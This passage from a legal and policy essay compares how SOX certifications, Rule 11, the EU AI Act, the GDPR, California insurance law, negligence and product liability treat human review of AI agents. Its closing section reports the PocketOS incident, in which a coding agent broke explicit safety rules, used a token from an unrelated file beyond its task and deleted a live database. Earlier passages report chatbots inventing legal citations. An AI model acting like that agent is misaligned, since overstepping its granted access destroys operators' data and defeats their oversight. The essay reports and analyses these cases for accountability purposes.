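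### What officers and lawyers certify when they sign

American law holds some people personally responsible for what they sign. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false or misleading statement.

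They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and that they designed those controls so that important information would reach them. They report their conclusions about how well the controls work, and they must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud involving employees with a significant role in the controls.

The officers who sign under section 302 have the power to change what they are vouching for. If the medical supplier were a public company and the agent's payments were large enough to affect its accounts, its chief financial officer would have to consider the 9-out-of-60 result before signing. She could then hire reviewers or slow the agent down. The accounts employee could do neither, so her signature on a similar certificate would mean very little.

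Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is a closer analogy to an employee clicking "approve". A lawyer who signs or files a court paper certifies that its arguments have legal support, based on an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". Judges assess that inquiry objectively, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a nonexistent case was real can still break the rule. Judges have had many opportunities to apply the rule since lawyers began using generative AI, because chatbots invent cases that look real.

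*Gentry v. Thompson* (2026), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, shows how responsibility can be divided between the person who used the AI and the person who reviewed the result. A junior lawyer for the city of New Orleans used ChatGPT to find cases for a brief in a civil rights suit. Nine of the cited cases did not exist, and he had not tried to read any of them. His supervisor, who had practiced law for roughly thirty years, reviewed the brief and substantially revised other parts of it. The supervisor admitted that he should have asked about the nine cases, particularly because they appeared in unusual bullet points.

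The judge fined the junior lawyer $250 and the supervisor $1,000, holding that the supervisor bore more responsibility because of his role and experience. A third lawyer, senior to them both, received a formal warning but no fine. The new City Attorney's name was also on the brief, but she had been sworn in only three days before it was filed, and the judge did not sanction her.

The supervisor rewrote much of the document, so his review was more than a formality. He still missed the part the AI had made up. His revisions would have counted in his favor under a test based only on signs of effort, but Rule 11 also requires a reasonable inquiry into the cases.

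Judges disagree on how to treat a lawyer who signs a filing but leaves the checking to someone else. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc*, a patent case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, the judge called on every lawyer in the signature blocks of two filings to answer for them. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) reports that the violation was signing filings that contained fabricated authority. Four lawyers paid a total of $12,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026). Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations* describes another case, in which two local lawyers had no part in creating the false citations but still broke the rule by signing. By contrast, a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern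 District of Pennsylvania fined only the New York lawyer who had drafted the filing, though both she and her local colleague had to send the ruling to other lawyers' organizations.

Ignoring a warning makes a reviewer's failure much worse, as it does under *Caremark*. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that a New York judge imposed case-ending sanctions after a lawyer kept filing false citations and refused to verify them.

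Rule 11 would hold the accounts employee to a stricter standard than anything in Delaware's oversight cases, but she is in a weaker position than a lawyer. A lawyer has professional training and can refuse to sign. A lawyer can also check a citation fairly easily by looking up whether the case exists. Establishing whether a doctor did $40,000 worth of consulting may take days, and an honest reviewer could get it wrong.

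The rule has not solved the problem among lawyers either. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that invented citations had become an even greater problem despite news stories, training and judges' warnings, and that it "shows no sign of abating". Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, questions how well Rule 11 deters lawyers from filing invented citations, and the article's subtitle calls for amending the rule. Lawyers also use AI much more than they did, so the increase in false citations does not prove that sanctions have no effect. But if so many trained professionals file unchecked work despite the risk of public sanctions, threatening an accounts employee with a fine is unlikely to make 18 seconds of review adequate.

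### Responsibility and the power to change the system

The obvious objection to testing reviewers like directors is that they lack directors' power. A board sets its own agenda, can demand reports and can replace the chief executive. The accounts employee can at most refuse a payment. She did not choose how long her queue is, which documents she sees or how her bonus is calculated. If she were judged on all six questions in the table, she would take the blame for other people's decisions.

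Personal liability could also fall on the weakest person involved, the reviewer. Her name is in the log, while the name of whoever set the queue probably isn't, so she could easily be blamed for the agent's mistakes. Compliance staff have a similar worry. Nicodemus wrote in *Worries DOJ is dumping AI responsibilities on compliance departments in ECCP update* that the 2024 guidance appeared to make compliance teams responsible for the safe use of AI across their firms.

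Both objections are persuasive if the tests are used to decide whether the employee is at fault. They lose most of their force if the tests assess her job instead. Responsibility for each bad answer should then follow the authority to change the system. At the medical supplier, that might mean:

- The employee answers for how she uses the time, documents and powers she has, and for any payment she approves knowing it is false.
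- Her manager answers for work targets, for what happens after a refusal and for passing on problems that he cannot fix.
- The chief financial officer answers for giving one person 1,200 payments a day, for what the agent may do without approval and for acting on the test result.
- The directors answer for making sure that serious failures reach them and for how they respond.

The employee's share of the blame grows as her conditions for reviewing payments improve. She can hardly be blamed for missing a sham contract if she had 18 seconds and a summary written by the agent. It is fairer to ask why she approved a payment for a report that did not exist if she had nine minutes, the original contract and a real right to refuse. Even then, more training or ordinary discipline would usually make more sense than damages, since she gained nothing from the payment and could not afford to repay it.

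Existing law partly supports dividing responsibility this way. Laster limited an officer's duty of oversight mostly to the officer's own area. Section 302 requires the people who run the company to certify, and the Louisiana judge fined the supervisor four times as much as the junior lawyer. But that judge also relied on the supervisor's long experience, and the Kansas sanctions seem to have depended on who signed, so the Rule 11 cases are mixed evidence at best.

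Baum and colleagues reach a similar result by moral argument. They hold that the person on whose behalf an agent acts must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. By "answer" they mean explaining one's reasons to others, not paying damages. They also divide failures of oversight into four kinds, each of which points to a different place to look for responsibility. For the medical supplier, a failure of specification could mean that nobody wrote a rule about payments to doctors; of translation, that someone wrote the rule but set it up wrongly in the software; of compliance, that the agent broke the rule; and of inspection, that nobody examined the results. The employee's click does not explain any of the first three failures.

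The principle is harder to apply when authority is divided. At many companies the technology department sets an agent's permissions, the finance department decides how many reviewers to employ and an outside developer updates the model. After a bad payment, each can plausibly say that another could have prevented it. The best remedy is probably to give one person, in advance, the authority to slow the agent down, send fewer payments to review or switch it off, and to give that person the test results. Delaware judges look for something similar when they ask which committee was responsible for a risk.

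Even after that person is named, the law must still settle how much care to demand of them, because Delaware's bad-faith standard would probably excuse a chief financial officer who, through carelessness, never asked how many errors got through.

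## The view that the law should require review that works

Other areas of law are stricter about carelessness than Delaware's duty of oversight. European and Californian statutes set requirements for the human review itself, and people injured by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence.

The argument for these stricter tests starts with people outside the company. The risk of judging directors by hindsight is a reason to be lenient about their personal liability, but it does little to excuse the company's review process. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a scan, the patient is harmed just as much if everyone at the insurer meant well. The insurer also decides how many doctors review claims and how much time they get, so it can prevent the mistake far more easily than the patient can.

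"Review that works" can mean that a person really made the decision, or that the review catches errors. The two often go together, but a doctor who studies a patient's file for nine minutes and reaches the wrong answer has made a real decision but failed to catch an error. Data-protection and health insurance law mostly require that a person really decide. The law of negligence, and perhaps the EU's AI Act, also take account of results.

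### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

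- understand what it can and can't do, monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14's wording on automation bias is weak. It requires that reviewers can stay aware of the tendency, but a reviewer who is aware of it may still approve too much. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

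The second paragraph of Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The medical supplier's accounts employee would fall short on at least two of these, because nobody has taught her that paying for referrals is a crime and she has no say over the agent's pace. The article doesn't mention time, but a regulator could reasonably treat time as part of the support she needs.

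Her job probably falls outside both articles anyway. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which sorts common agents by the laws that apply to them, classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but one that processes invoices only if it also judges creditworthiness. So if the medical supplier had a European office, it might owe these duties for the agent that ranks applicants there but not for the one that pays doctors. Many uses are harder to place. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

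Nobody has to comply with either article yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would explain them were late, and the EU postponed both articles in an amendment that took effect on July 27. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the high-risk duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI covered by EU product laws, such as those on medical devices.

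Even then, deployers may have fairly little to do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a developer must design for oversight and tell the deployer how to carry it out, but that the deployer has no clear duty to do so. That reading may be too pessimistic, because Article 26 also requires deployers to use a system according to its instructions. It leaves them free to organize their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures" that the developer indicated, which seems to imply that they will implement them. Still, a deployer's duties depend heavily on what the developer wrote, and a developer that wants to sell its agent has little reason to demand nine minutes of review per decision.

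### Whether anyone can follow and stop an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues object, more basically, that Article 14 assumes people can follow what a system is doing as it happens and can halt or reverse it. Both are hard with an agent that works faster than people can read, particularly if it hands tasks to other agents. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated what should trigger it. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which doesn't always exist. If the medical supplier's hiring agent has already emailed 300 rejections, stopping it won't bring back applicants who have since taken other jobs.

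Nannini and colleagues worry about drift, where an agent's behavior changes during use, for instance because it accumulates memories of earlier tasks. They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

These two papers describe much the same problem but draw different conclusions. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act suits agents poorly and that policymakers need to change course. Nannini and colleagues treat the requirements as fixed and conclude that untraceable agents fail to meet them. The second position seems stronger as a reading of Article 14, which ties the amount of oversight to a system's risks and autonomy. If an agent acts too fast for a person to follow, its developer can make it wait for approval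 before any irreversible step. This slows the agent, and it helps only if the person approving has a real chance to refuse.

According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data-protection authority advised in February 2026 that an agent should have human oversight if it processes input from untrusted sources, accesses sensitive data and takes actions that affect people. The medical supplier's payment agent could easily do all three, because it reads bills that outsiders wrote, may see patient records attached to them, and pays or refuses to pay individual doctors. The rule is easy to apply because it depends on what the agent does and not on how the law classifies it, but it doesn't establish whether the oversight is any good.

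### Token human involvement in data-protection law

European privacy law faced the problem of nominal approval long before AI agents. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

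The word "solely" leaves companies an obvious loophole, since they can have an employee click on each decision. EU regulators tried to close it in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human oversight must be meaningful and not just "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output without any real influence on the result does not count as oversight.

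Under this rule, the law treats a decision with only nominal approval as if no human had been involved, so Article 22 still applies even if the company acted in good faith. This is a neat solution because it removes one of the main benefits of sham approval, although a regulator still has to find out what the employee did.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, which estimates how likely a person is to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have struggled to get an explanation, since the bank made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

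The judgment matters for AI agents because a decision can count as automated even if a person gives the final approval. A developer whose software ranks job applicants might be making automated decisions about them even if each employer has a manager sign the rejection letters. But the court did not define how much reliance is too much, and it was not asked to judge the quality of a particular bank employee's review.

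The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended its version in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful", but whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The amendment put the regulators' idea into statute but made the consequences of failing the test milder. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and let them respond, ask for a human and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that these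 are still under negotiation.

Data-protection law leaves a serious gap in cases like the medical supplier's $40,000 payment, because it protects the person a decision affects, and here that person is the doctor who received the money. An honest doctor whom the agent wrongly refused to pay might be able to complain that nobody had really considered his invoice, but a doctor with a sham contract has no reason to complain that the reviewer approved his payment too quickly.

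### Cigna and the doctors who pushed the button

American patients have made a similar argument in court against the health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims that do not match its criteria. Cigna doctors then sign off the denials in batches. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported, citing documents, that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one doctor could review them all in about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. ProPublica also reported, according to Courthouse News, that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month.

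Patients sued the same year. According to their complaint, Cigna's insurance policies promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna answered that its doctors did decide, since they were the ones using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that defense in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He assumed, without deciding, that Cigna was entitled to the most generous standard for interpreting its own policies. He held that even under that standard, Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading conflicted with the policies' plain language.

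He also let a claim proceed under a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, on the patients' account, the doctors could not "even provide oversight for the algorithm" when they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. This is about as directly as a court has addressed nominal approval. Drozd inferred from the speed alone that the human review was not real. The patients did not have to show that any doctor or director acted in bad faith.

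But he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he took the patients' allegations as true. No court has found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim or that PxDx made the decisions. Cigna disputes the patients' account. It called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

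Much of the lawsuit failed at this stage. Three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer swore that everyone whose claim is denied through PxDx gets a separate letter, and there were no such letters for these three. Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the policy terms that covered their treatment, but he allowed them to try again. The remaining patients can still seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims, so they may be able to force a change in the review without proving that any particular denial was wrong.

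The case is moving slowly. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that its employees were still testifying. The trial was set for November 30, 2027.

California tightened its law while the suit was pending. Under the *Physicians Make Decisions Act*, in force since January 2025, AI, algorithms and other software tools may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Because the law covers software tools generally, an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. A licensed professional must decide, after reviewing the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law sets no minimum review time, but 1.2 seconds is too short to consider a medical history. Insurers must also periodically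 review how their software performs.

Both the old law and the new one mainly protect the patient's right to have a qualified person decide. An insurer could comply by hiring enough doctors to read every file, even if they agreed with the software nearly every time. Their agreement might mean the software is good or the doctors defer to it too readily. To find out which, someone would have to check the doctors' decisions against an independent judgment of what each patient needed.

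### Negligence and the value of better review

Negligence law deals more directly with whether precautions reduce harm. An injured person can generally recover damages if the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and caused the injury by breaching it. Judges sometimes decide what is reasonable using the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

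Suppose the medical supplier also uses an AI agent to choose substitutes when a hospital orders something out of stock, and a pharmacist approves each choice. Longer reviews would cost $100,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious injury from 3% to 1%. If such an injury would cause $8 million of harm, the longer reviews would prevent an expected $160,000 of harm a year, which is more than they cost, so a company that skips them is negligent. If they cut the chance only to 2%, they would prevent an expected $80,000 of harm a year, and the company may reasonably skip them.

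A company gets no credit for effort in this calculation. A training course that leaves the chance of injury at 3% counts for nothing, even if the managers sincerely believed in it. But the company doesn't have to catch every error. It can show that removing the remaining risk would have cost too much, and an injury does not by itself prove carelessness.

Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the online Digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that courts need to be more specific about what reasonable care means for human oversight. Htin, a privacy and AI safety lawyer, objects that current laws require a human to be present without making sure that the human can do the job. The proposal divides responsibility three ways:

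- The deployer must design the reviewer's job around what people can actually do. It should sometimes slow the decision down on purpose, show when the AI is working outside familiar conditions and train reviewers on its failures.
- The developer must show that its system is robust and that people can oversee it. If the system causes harm that nobody can explain, courts should presume that the developer was negligent unless it proves that it followed a recognized risk-management standard.
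- Both must keep monitoring the system after release. Developers should fix newly discovered faults, and deployers should report serious failures and near misses to a central database.

Htin's examples of slowing a decision down include requiring a judge to enter reasons for a sentence before seeing the computer's risk score. The medical supplier could similarly have the accounts employee write down what work a doctor did before she sees the agent's proposed payment. She would work from the original contract and report, so if she found no report, she would have nothing to write.

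Htin also claims that some reviews are impossible. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumors that doctors cannot see, asking a doctor to verify its findings makes little sense. The cost of the precaution then "approaches infinity", and the Hand formula either breaks down or excuses the hospital. This argument seems hasty, because the hospital could take other precautions, such as ordering a second type of scan, limiting the tool to cases where a false alarm does little damage, or not using it. A judge can compare the cost of any of these with the harm it would prevent.

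The proposal is stronger on who should pay for improvements. A developer can build a warning for unusual cases once, for every customer, whereas each deployer would have to identify those cases separately. But the deployer controls how many decisions each reviewer faces. Making both responsible seems right, although in a lawsuit each would probably blame the other.

American courts also often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, as opposed to injuries or damaged property. A bad $40,000 payment therefore usually would not lead to an ordinary negligence claim, although a patient injured by the pharmacist's mistake could bring one.

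### How these standards differ from Delaware's

| | Who is protected | What is tested | What must be proved | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's duty of oversight | The company, and through it the shareholders | Whether directors and officers tried to monitor and respond | Bad faith | The company, or a shareholder suing on its behalf |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whose health, safety or rights a high-risk system could harm | Whether people can effectively oversee the system, and whether those assigned are competent, trained and authorized | A breach of the requirements | Mainly national regulators; the EU's AI Office for some systems |
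| GDPR Article 22 and the UK test | The person whom the decision affects | Whether a human had a real influence on it | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement, and no valid exception or safeguards | Data-protection authorities, or the person in court |
| California's health insurance rules and Cigna's promise | Patients | Whether a qualified professional made the medical decision | A breach of the statute or the policy | State regulators, or patients in court |
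| Negligence | People who suffer injury or property damage | Whether the company took reasonable care, given the risk | Duty, carelessness, causation and harm | The injured person in court |

The biggest practical difference is probably in what has to be proved. A shareholder suing under Delaware law has to show what directors knew, which directors rarely write down. The Cigna patients could rely on the number of claims and the time doctors reportedly spent on each. A company's own systems record figures like these automatically, and Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The medical supplier's approval log would be good evidence that the employee had only 18 seconds per payment.

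Someone still has to look at the log. People who receive a decision can't see how long the reviewer spent on it. Randall Rentsch, one of the Cigna patients, received a letter mentioning PxDx years before the suit, but says he learned from ProPublica's 2023 article that Cigna was using it to review claims. Regulators can ask, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that regulators have the money and technical skill to supervise AI agents well. Shareholders at least have a legal right to inspect some company records, and lawyers who look for these cases.

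None of the stricter standards covers the medical supplier's original payment design. The payment agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, the doctor with the sham contract won't complain, and the loss is purely financial. These laws developed around patients, loan applicants and accident victims, who have a reason to object when a decision goes wrong. Bad payments harm the company or a public program such as Medicare, and the law still relies on prosecutors and shareholders to pursue those harms.

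### Hindsight and new checklists

The best argument against an effectiveness test is the worry about hindsight that also supports Delaware's bad-faith rule. Htin shares this worry and thinks the problem is especially bad with AI. Engineers can usually explain why a bolt broke, but even a developer may be unable to explain why its model made a mistake, so a court may infer carelessness from the harm.

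A company can answer much of this objection by planting errors, because that lets it measure its review before anything goes wrong. If the employee caught 15% of planted errors in March, a judge can tell without hindsight that the review was poor when a sham contract got through in June. Deciding what catch rate would have been good enough is harder. Few people would defend 15%, but nobody has established whether a company should aim for 60% or 95%, and the answer surely depends on how much harm the errors would do.

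Suppose a legislature set the target at 80% for everyone. The medical supplier could then plant 54 duplicate bills and wrong amounts and only six sham contracts. An employee who caught 51 of the 54 and none of the six would pass with 85%, although she missed every illegal payment. So a company could meet a fixed target with real tests and still not show that its reviewers catch illegal payments.

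Vaguer standards also encourage checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when a reviewer understands a system well enough. A company that cannot tell whether it complies will probably collect things it can show a regulator, such as training certificates and a diagram showing a stop button. The official technical standards may not help much. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the members of the committee writing them come largely from industry, and the standard on accuracy describes ways to measure it but does not set a required level.

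Htin's proposal has the same weakness. Htin would let companies cite any widely recognized standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, to give them some certainty. Texas already protects developers that comply with the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Such standards may well improve safety, but a developer could defend itself by producing the right documents, much as Kandi's directors relied on their audit committee and its charter.

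These objections count more against a fixed score or a list of approved documents than against measuring results. A law could require companies to test their human reviewers regularly, report separately on the most serious kinds of error, and change the process or limit the agent when the results are bad. Judges could apply that rule without guessing what a perfect reviewer would have caught. The rule would work much better if someone outside the company chose the planted errors, since a manager who wants a good score has a reason to pick easy ones.

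## The view that the company should pay whether or not a human approved

Judging human review is difficult, whether a court looks for effort or for results. The law could avoid the problem by making a company pay for the harm its AI agent does to outsiders, however well or badly an employee checked the agent's work.

The medical supplier's second agent, which chooses substitutes for out-of-stock products, shows why this idea is appealing. A patient might have a severe reaction to a substitute that a pharmacist approved. The supplier, not the patient, chose the agent, decided which products it could pick from and set the pharmacist's workload, and the supplier kept the money the agent saved.

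This view has two versions. Under attribution, a court treats the agent's choice as the supplier's own and asks whether it would have been wrongful if a human had made it. The supplier pays if a careful pharmacist would have rejected the substitute. Under strict liability, the supplier pays for any injury the agent causes, even if a careful pharmacist would have picked the same product. The pharmacist's approval is no defense under either version. Attribution seems easier to defend, because suppliers with human staff don't usually pay when a patient reacts badly to a product that anyone would have chosen.

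### Vicarious liability and the missing worker

If a human pharmacist had chosen the substitute, the supplier would be vicariously liable once the patient showed that the pharmacist worked for it, was careless, and made the mistake in the course of her job.

The first two steps fail when software makes the choice. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. An AI agent is not a person, so it can't owe the patient a duty of care or breach one. The American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly.

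The patient can still argue that the pharmacist herself was careless in approving the substitute. But if the supplier gave her 18 seconds per order and she did what anyone could do in that time, she may not have been careless. A court might decide that a professional shouldn't sign at all under those conditions. If it doesn't, the patient has to prove that the supplier was careless in designing the pharmacist's job, and the case again depends on the quality of the review. Vicarious liability can therefore be weakest where the company has made real review impossible.

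The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a way around this in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Their proposal, which amounts to attribution, would hold AI to objective standards of conduct so that nobody could lower their duty of care by replacing a human with software.

### Air Canada's chatbot and later rulings

Some courts have attributed an automated system's output to the company that runs it. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

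Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The Air Canada case is weaker support for strict liability than its fame suggests. The tribunal found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts.

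Two weeks later, a German court in Kiel ruled against a business-information service whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The service could not avoid liability by arguing that no human had taken part. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers who used it. This theory avoids the problem that software can't be a legal agent, because it treats the software company as the agent.

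Some statutes go further. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets automated systems form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Companies can still dispute causation or foreseeability, and in a negligence case they can argue that their review was reasonable.

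Treating an agent's act as the company's own works less well when liability depends on what someone knew or intended. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, about the main federal hacking law, which requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. If an agent breaks into one without instructions, perhaps nobody intended it. The $40,000 payment raises a similar difficulty because the kickback law requires knowledge. If no employee knew that the consulting was a sham, attributing the agent's payment to the company does not establish that the company knew.

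### Claims against the developer

The patient could also sue whoever built the agent. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness.

The EU is about to extend this clearly to software. Nannini and colleagues include its revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that developers of AI agents face. The directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, although courts may presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it must disclose. A third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. So if a defective agent proposed a dangerous substitute, its developer couldn't pay the patient less because a pharmacist had approved it. The directive doesn't compensate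 businesses or cover purely financial losses, so it would not apply to the $40,000 payment.

American law is less settled, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app. The judge allowed them only as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. In many states, a plaintiff who claims that a design was defective must prove that a safer one was practical, which is close to proving negligence.

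In the United States, a human reviewer might also help the developer's defense. Drug makers can generally meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. The agent's developer could argue that it likewise met its duty by warning the pharmacist to check every substitute. That argument should fail if the developer advertised the agent as a way to approve hundreds of orders an hour, because it would have known that nobody could follow the warning at that pace.

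### Contracts that send the loss back to the customer

Even if the law makes both companies liable, their contract can determine which of them bears the loss in the end. Meson reports that most AI vendors' contracts cap the vendor's liability at one month's fee. If the supplier pays the developer $2,000 a month for the agent under such a contract and owes the patient $8 million, it can recover only $2,000 from the developer.

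Contracts can also make the customer responsible for checking. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use required users to evaluate output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate". Under a clause like this, a developer can answer a complaint about its agent by asking what the customer's reviewer did. The customer may have a reason to record approvals it knows are nominal, because a log without them would show a breach of the contract.

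None of this binds the patient, who never signed the contract. But if the patient sues the developer directly, an indemnity clause, also common, may require the supplier to reimburse the developer. A large hospital chain can negotiate better terms, but a small deployer usually takes the standard contract. A rule that makes deployers pay will therefore often leave the loss with the business that knows least about how the agent works.

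### Moral crumple zones and liability sponges

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light led operators to think that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts nevertheless blamed human error. The accounts employee who sees an agent's summary but not the contract behind it has the same kind of problem.

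The legal scholar Melanie Fink uses "liability sponge" for a reviewer who can't realistically prevent a failure but bears the legal responsibility for it. Elish's term is mainly about blame and Fink's about liability, and the two can fall on different people.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks, and a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the fault, because federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little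 about the boredom that comes with watching a machine.

Making the company pay would remove one reason to use employees to absorb blame, since blaming the pharmacist wouldn't reduce what the supplier owes the patient. The supplier could still fire her or tell reporters she made a mistake. In some legal systems, it might even seek the money from her. In 1957, Britain's highest court let an employer make a truck driver reimburse it for damages it owed because of his careless driving. Employers rarely do this, but a law meant to protect reviewers should prohibit it.

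### PocketOS and the token that could delete everything

Some failures involve no approval. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the agent ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it. It found a token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the company's live database, and the backups were lost with it. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

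*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours before PocketOS got its data back. The agent broke explicit safety rules that the company had given it. Those rules were only instructions, and the token gave the agent enough access to break them.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and its founder, Jeremy Crane, said he had no idea it could also delete data. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticizes Railway for issuing such powerful tokens and PocketOS for storing one among its files. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Railway's explanation that a deletion on its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same command sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since given deletions sent by software the same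 48-hour delay.

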